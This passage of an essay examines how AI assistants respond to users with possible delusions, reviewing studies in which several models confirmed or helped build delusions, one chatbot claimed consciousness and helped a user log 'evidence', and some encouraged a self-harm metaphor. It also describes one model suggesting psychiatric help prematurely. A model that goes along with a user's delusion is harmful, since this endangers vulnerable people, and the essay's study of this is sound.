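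Noordhof doubts that people with delusions must be less rational than people who believe conspiracy theories. He discusses delusions with a single theme, such as the belief that an impostor has replaced a loved one. People with these delusions are usually trying to explain a strange experience of their own, and most of us trust our own experience over what others tell us. Someone who accepts a conspiracy theory against the word of established experts has often had no such experience, and has just trusted the less reliable of two groups. Noordhof concludes that conspiracy belief can be at least as irrational as delusion when the believer is aware of the theory's faults, but he doesn't want to treat conspiracy believers as ill. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* goes further and argues that neither kind of belief generally comes from a disorder in how people form beliefs.

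If they are right, how poorly someone reasons is not a reliable sign of whether they need help. Mara may feel a jolt of recognition when she reads a headline and reason about it much as anyone would, but she would still need help if the experience kept her awake every night.

### Why an assistant cannot diagnose

The strangeness of a belief also doesn't reliably show that it is a delusion. Flat-earthers believe something wildly implausible and mostly cause no trouble. People had delusions about radios, satellites and implanted chips long before chatbots, as Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* recounts, but radios and satellites do exist and some people are under surveillance. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* advises clinicians that implausibility is rarely the issue and that they should ask how firmly the person holds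 the belief, how much of their mental life it takes up, whether it stops them functioning and whether they have other signs of psychosis.

Someone who reads incident reports at weekends and someone who has taped over their windows and stopped going to work could both type the same sentence about a laboratory hiding an escaped model. Only the second person needs a doctor, but an assistant can't tell from that sentence which of them wrote it.

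Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that clinicians find out by taking a "technological history". They would ask which systems the patient uses, for how long and how late at night, whether the patient has named the AI or thinks it is sentient, whether its replies have affected important decisions, and what happens when the patient stops using it. They would also ask about sleep, work, relationships and self-care. An assistant can ask some of these questions, but it can't examine Mara, speak to her family or rule out a drug or an illness as the cause. Clinicians find borderline cases hard too. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* describes "delusion-like beliefs", which don't meet the criteria for a delusion but are easy to mistake for delusions.

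An assistant that screened all its users for signs of psychosis or mania could also be wrong about most of the people it flagged, even if it was fairly accurate. Au Yeung and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of either condition. Suppose an assistant could spot 90 percent of these people and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 who showed such signs, along with 9,993 of the others, so only about 6 percent of the people it flagged would show them. That share would be higher among users who think an AI is signalling to them, but nobody knows how much higher.

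The popular label "AI psychosis" can do harm even when it seems to fit. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and it implies that the AI caused the illness, which researchers have not established. Most reported cases involve delusions without the other features of psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues also worry that people may begin to interpret their experiences through a label they picked up online or from a chatbot.

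### Thirty messages to fifteen models

Sterna and colleagues' *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* shows how differently models handle a user whose delusions slowly get worse. The researchers wrote 30 messages, one for each day, and sent them in the same order to 15 models in November and December 2025. On day 1 the user is stressed by remote work and asks whether companies or governments might be tracking his data. On day 2 he has noticed ads that match conversations he had at home, and on day 3 he has slept badly.

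From day 14 the script becomes steadily more self-sealing. The user wonders how many people realise that their devices shape their beliefs, and he asks whether a friend's defensiveness is a sign of manipulation. On day 18 he asks whether people's failure to acknowledge the manipulation is evidence that it works, and a day later he suggests that their denials are part of it. The assistant enters the plot on day 21. By day 25 he thinks it is sending him signals that nobody else receives, and on day 27 he proposes that it is a failed experiment which became self-aware and refused to manipulate people. He ends by asking whether it is his ally.

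Four psychology students rated the replies. They looked for the point where each model began to treat the messages as possible signs of a mental health problem ("clinical reading" in the table). A separate check recorded when a model advised the user to use it less or stop using it.

| Pattern | Models | First clinical reading | First advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very early clinical reading | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
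| Recognition without that advice | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | Never |
| Late or unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21–26 | Days 21–29, but never for Opus 3 |
| Helping to build the delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never |
| None of the four | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Days 5 and 6 | Day 7 |

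The models that never interpreted the user's messages as possible symptoms of mental illness still responded to his decline. As the month went on, they gave fewer technical explanations and more emotional support, but they kept going along with his story. An assistant makes the same mistake with Mara if it sympathises with her fear and also accepts that the watcher is real.

It is less clear that earlier intervention is always better. By day 3 the user had reported stress, one bad night and some suspicious advertisements, and had asked whether companies could track people closely enough to influence their habits, which plenty of healthy people have asked. The researchers call Haiku's response premature because it recommended leaving the conversation before there had been much chance to reassure the user or examine his reasons. They also knew how the script would end, but that information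 wasn't available to any model on day 3. They did not run a matching script in which the suspicion stayed reasonable, so their results can't show how often an early clinical reading would have been wrong.

By day 20, the assistant has much stronger reason to change its approach. The user is increasingly alone, has explained away the doubts of friends and colleagues, and thinks those people's lack of awareness may be deliberate. An assistant could respond to all of this without naming an illness.

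The models date from about 2025, and each had only one conversation. The script was fixed, so the model's reply didn't affect the next message. The experiment measured what the models detected, but it can't show whether any reply would have helped.

### Distress inside a story

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a delusional story makes a model less likely to act on distress that it would otherwise take seriously. The study used 30 fictional users based on 40 reported cases. Eleven believed that the chatbot was sentient or godlike, and the rest were in love with it or believed they had a spiritual mission. A language model played each user in 16-turn conversations that ended with hints of self-harm, suicide or violence. Every delusional conversation had a matching one in which the same user was equally distressed but had no delusion. The study included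 4,200 conversations with six models.

In the delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of their turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 percent. The story also affected whether some models offered help. During the most dangerous phase, one small model, OLMo-3-7B, directed the user to support in 66 percent of the ordinary conversations but only 22 percent of the delusional ones.

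When asked to assess the user's distress, these models rated it as at least moderate in 88 to 99 percent of the dangerous delusional turns, nearly as often as in the ordinary ones. Yet they answered as though the story had changed what the distress meant. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that accumulated agreement is the cause. Long runs of accepting the user's premises were associated with fewer offers of help in delusional conversations, but slightly more in ordinary ones.

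Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not stop it from confirming delusions. Telling it to check for delusional beliefs and then plan its response made it confirm them less often, but the check was unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62 percent of the turns that had none, while OLMo missed 80 percent of the turns that contained one. With Mara, the first error would mean treating her as ill for being upset, and the second would mean continuing the story.

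Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the safest models in this study, although it seemed too hasty in the 30-day script. Both results make sense if Haiku is quick to see illness, which helps when a user is plainly deluded and talking about harm but not when the user has asked a question about advertisements. Haiku was also more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, which was about as safe. However, the study used simulated users and did not include persecutory delusions, which are closest to Mara's fear of being steered.

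### What a long history does

Mara's assistant also has to respond after months of agreeing with her. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a history affects a model. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee log evidence. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, presenting the chatbot's replies as each model's own. Each model answered up to 16 worrying messages, such as a plan to stop taking medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky and for protective behaviour.

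| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, then levelled off |

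So a long history doesn't have to make a model accept the user's story. The two safer models treated what Lee had said earlier as a reason for concern. GPT-5.2, for instance, offered him ways to test the simulation when it had no history, but refused after reading 50 turns because his interpretations were becoming fixed. An assistant that has seen Mara deteriorate should likewise not propose the headline test, even though it might suit her when she is doing better.

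Gemini often tried to protect Lee without questioning the simulation, which Nicholls and colleagues call harm reduction within the frame. It urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers because, it said, they protected his ability to catalogue glitches. This may help someone through an evening, but the advice depends on the story, and Lee could reject it by deciding that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation's rules. Claude occasionally did the same when it had the full conversation history, and once told Lee that it wasn't denying his awakening.

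In the best replies, the chatbot admitted its earlier part in the story, explained why it was changing course and stayed friendly. Nicholls and colleagues think this makes a correction feel less like a betrayal. But an overly dramatic admission can imply a motive that nobody can check. Claude's did when it told Lee, "I got caught up in the beauty of the framework we were building", and so did ChatGPT's confession to Eugene Torres. An assistant can simply apologise to Mara for agreeing without evidence.

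GPT-5.2's replies had a different drawback. They were long and full of lists, which Nicholls and colleagues thought could make them feel like a manual. The study can't show which style works best, because these were single replies to one invented history and no real patient read them.

### Neither arguing nor joining in

The usual clinical advice is to avoid both confronting a delusion and going along with it. Aquilina and colleagues call this "non-collusive empathy". The clinician acknowledges what the person is going through without agreeing with the belief, and turns the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help.

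Clinicians don't find delusions easy to discuss. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* notes that arguing about a delusion is unlikely to win immediate agreement, and that many psychiatrists avoid the subject for fear of colluding. But their patients often want to talk about it. *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* describes a common "doctor-knows-best" approach, in which the clinician tells the patient that the belief is a symptom. An assistant does much the same, though it isn't a doctor, when it answers Mara's questions about headlines with a paragraph on psychosis.

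The experiments in which an AI lowered conspiracy beliefs by giving people facts recruited ordinary believers. They were not designed to test people with delusions, which a few minutes of facts are unlikely to remove. This difference partly explains why their results seem to conflict with this advice.

Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis also examines the evidence for a belief, but the therapist and patient do it together, over time and once they trust each other. Clinicians mainly warn against trying to win the argument. An assistant can therefore show Mara the older copy of the headline once, calmly, and see how she responds. If she is curious, they can keep discussing the evidence. If she becomes more frightened or starts to suspect the newspaper, more evidence is unlikely to help that night, and the assistant should turn to how she is feeling. The assistant still can't diagnose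 her from her reaction, since many of the ordinary believers in the experiments didn't change their minds either.

### When to suggest help

There is a good argument for suggesting help early. Sterna and colleagues cite research showing that psychological treatment before a first acute episode can substantially reduce the number of people who develop psychosis. Waiting for certainty could miss the chance to prevent it. The stakes are high, since one of the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied died by suicide.

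But a premature referral can harm someone with a reasonable suspicion. If an assistant had told a user to see a psychiatrist because he correctly suspected OpenAI's agents in early September 2026, it would have insulted him and taught him to keep his next suspicion to himself. It might also have made him less willing to seek help if he later needed it. Stigma already keeps people from care. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* describes families whose fear and shame led them to avoid mental health services for a relative.

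Much of this conflict disappears if the assistant bases the suggestion on how the person is living rather than on whether the story is true. "You've slept three hours a night this week, and a doctor could help with that" is good advice whether or not a laboratory is hiding something. Mara can take it without admitting that she is deluded, and the assistant hasn't claimed to know anything it doesn't.

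The more harm a response would do if it were mistaken, the more evidence the assistant should have before giving it. One worrying remark is enough reason to ask Mara whether she has been sleeping, because the question does almost no harm if she is well. Suggesting that she see a doctor requires more evidence, such as several bad nights, missed work or a fear that won't go away. The assistant is never in a position to tell her that she has a delusion, and doing so could cause serious harm if it were wrong. If she mentions killing herself or hurting someone, the assistant should act at once, because asking an unnecessary question about her safety is a much smaller mistake than missing an emergency.

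### What should change when there are warning signs

Sleeplessness, isolation, fear and talk of harm should each change how the assistant writes. Its replies should become shorter, because a frightened person can't use six paragraphs and a longer reply gives her more to misread. It should stop adding to the story, including by inventing possible motives for the hidden intelligence, running searches about it or continuing the thriller about Lantern. It shouldn't help her plan anything based on the story, such as confronting her sister or stopping a medicine.

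The assistant should also direct Mara towards other people. *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis* may be a better model for this than psychiatry, because its guidance is for ordinary people trying to help. Two expert panels agreed on 325 statements, which cover how to respond to delusions, encourage professional help and act in a crisis. An assistant can't sit with Mara or drive her to a clinic, as a first aider could, so it needs to help her find someone who can. If she suspects her sister, the assistant should ask who else she trusts.

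People may use the language of the story to talk about harm. When Lee described his body as a chrysalis that had to dissolve, Grok and GPT-4o treated this as a beginning and encouraged him. Gemini objected, but it based its argument on the rules of the simulation. The assistant should ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide. If there is immediate danger, it should tell them to call emergency services or a crisis line and to ask someone to stay with them.

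Suppose Mara writes at four in the morning that she hasn't slept for three nights, that the headlines are getting angrier and that she is afraid to stay in her flat. The assistant might answer:

"That sounds exhausting and frightening. I don't think anyone is sending you messages, but we don't have to settle that now. Are you thinking of hurting yourself or anyone else? Could someone you trust come over or talk to you on the phone? Three nights without sleep is a good reason to see a doctor today, whatever is behind the headlines."

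Here the assistant states its view in half a sentence, so that Mara doesn't mistake its kindness for agreement, and then asks what it most needs to know. If she says the doctor will be part of it too, the assistant shouldn't defend the medical profession at length. It can ask which doctor or nurse she has trusted before, and whether a friend could go with her. If she says she might hurt herself, the assistant should give her the emergency number before discussing the headlines.

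She may return a week later, rested, and ask again whether the laboratory is hiding an escaped model. Her bad nights don't affect whether this is true, so the assistant should examine the evidence as carefully as it would have before, while staying alert to how she is sleeping.
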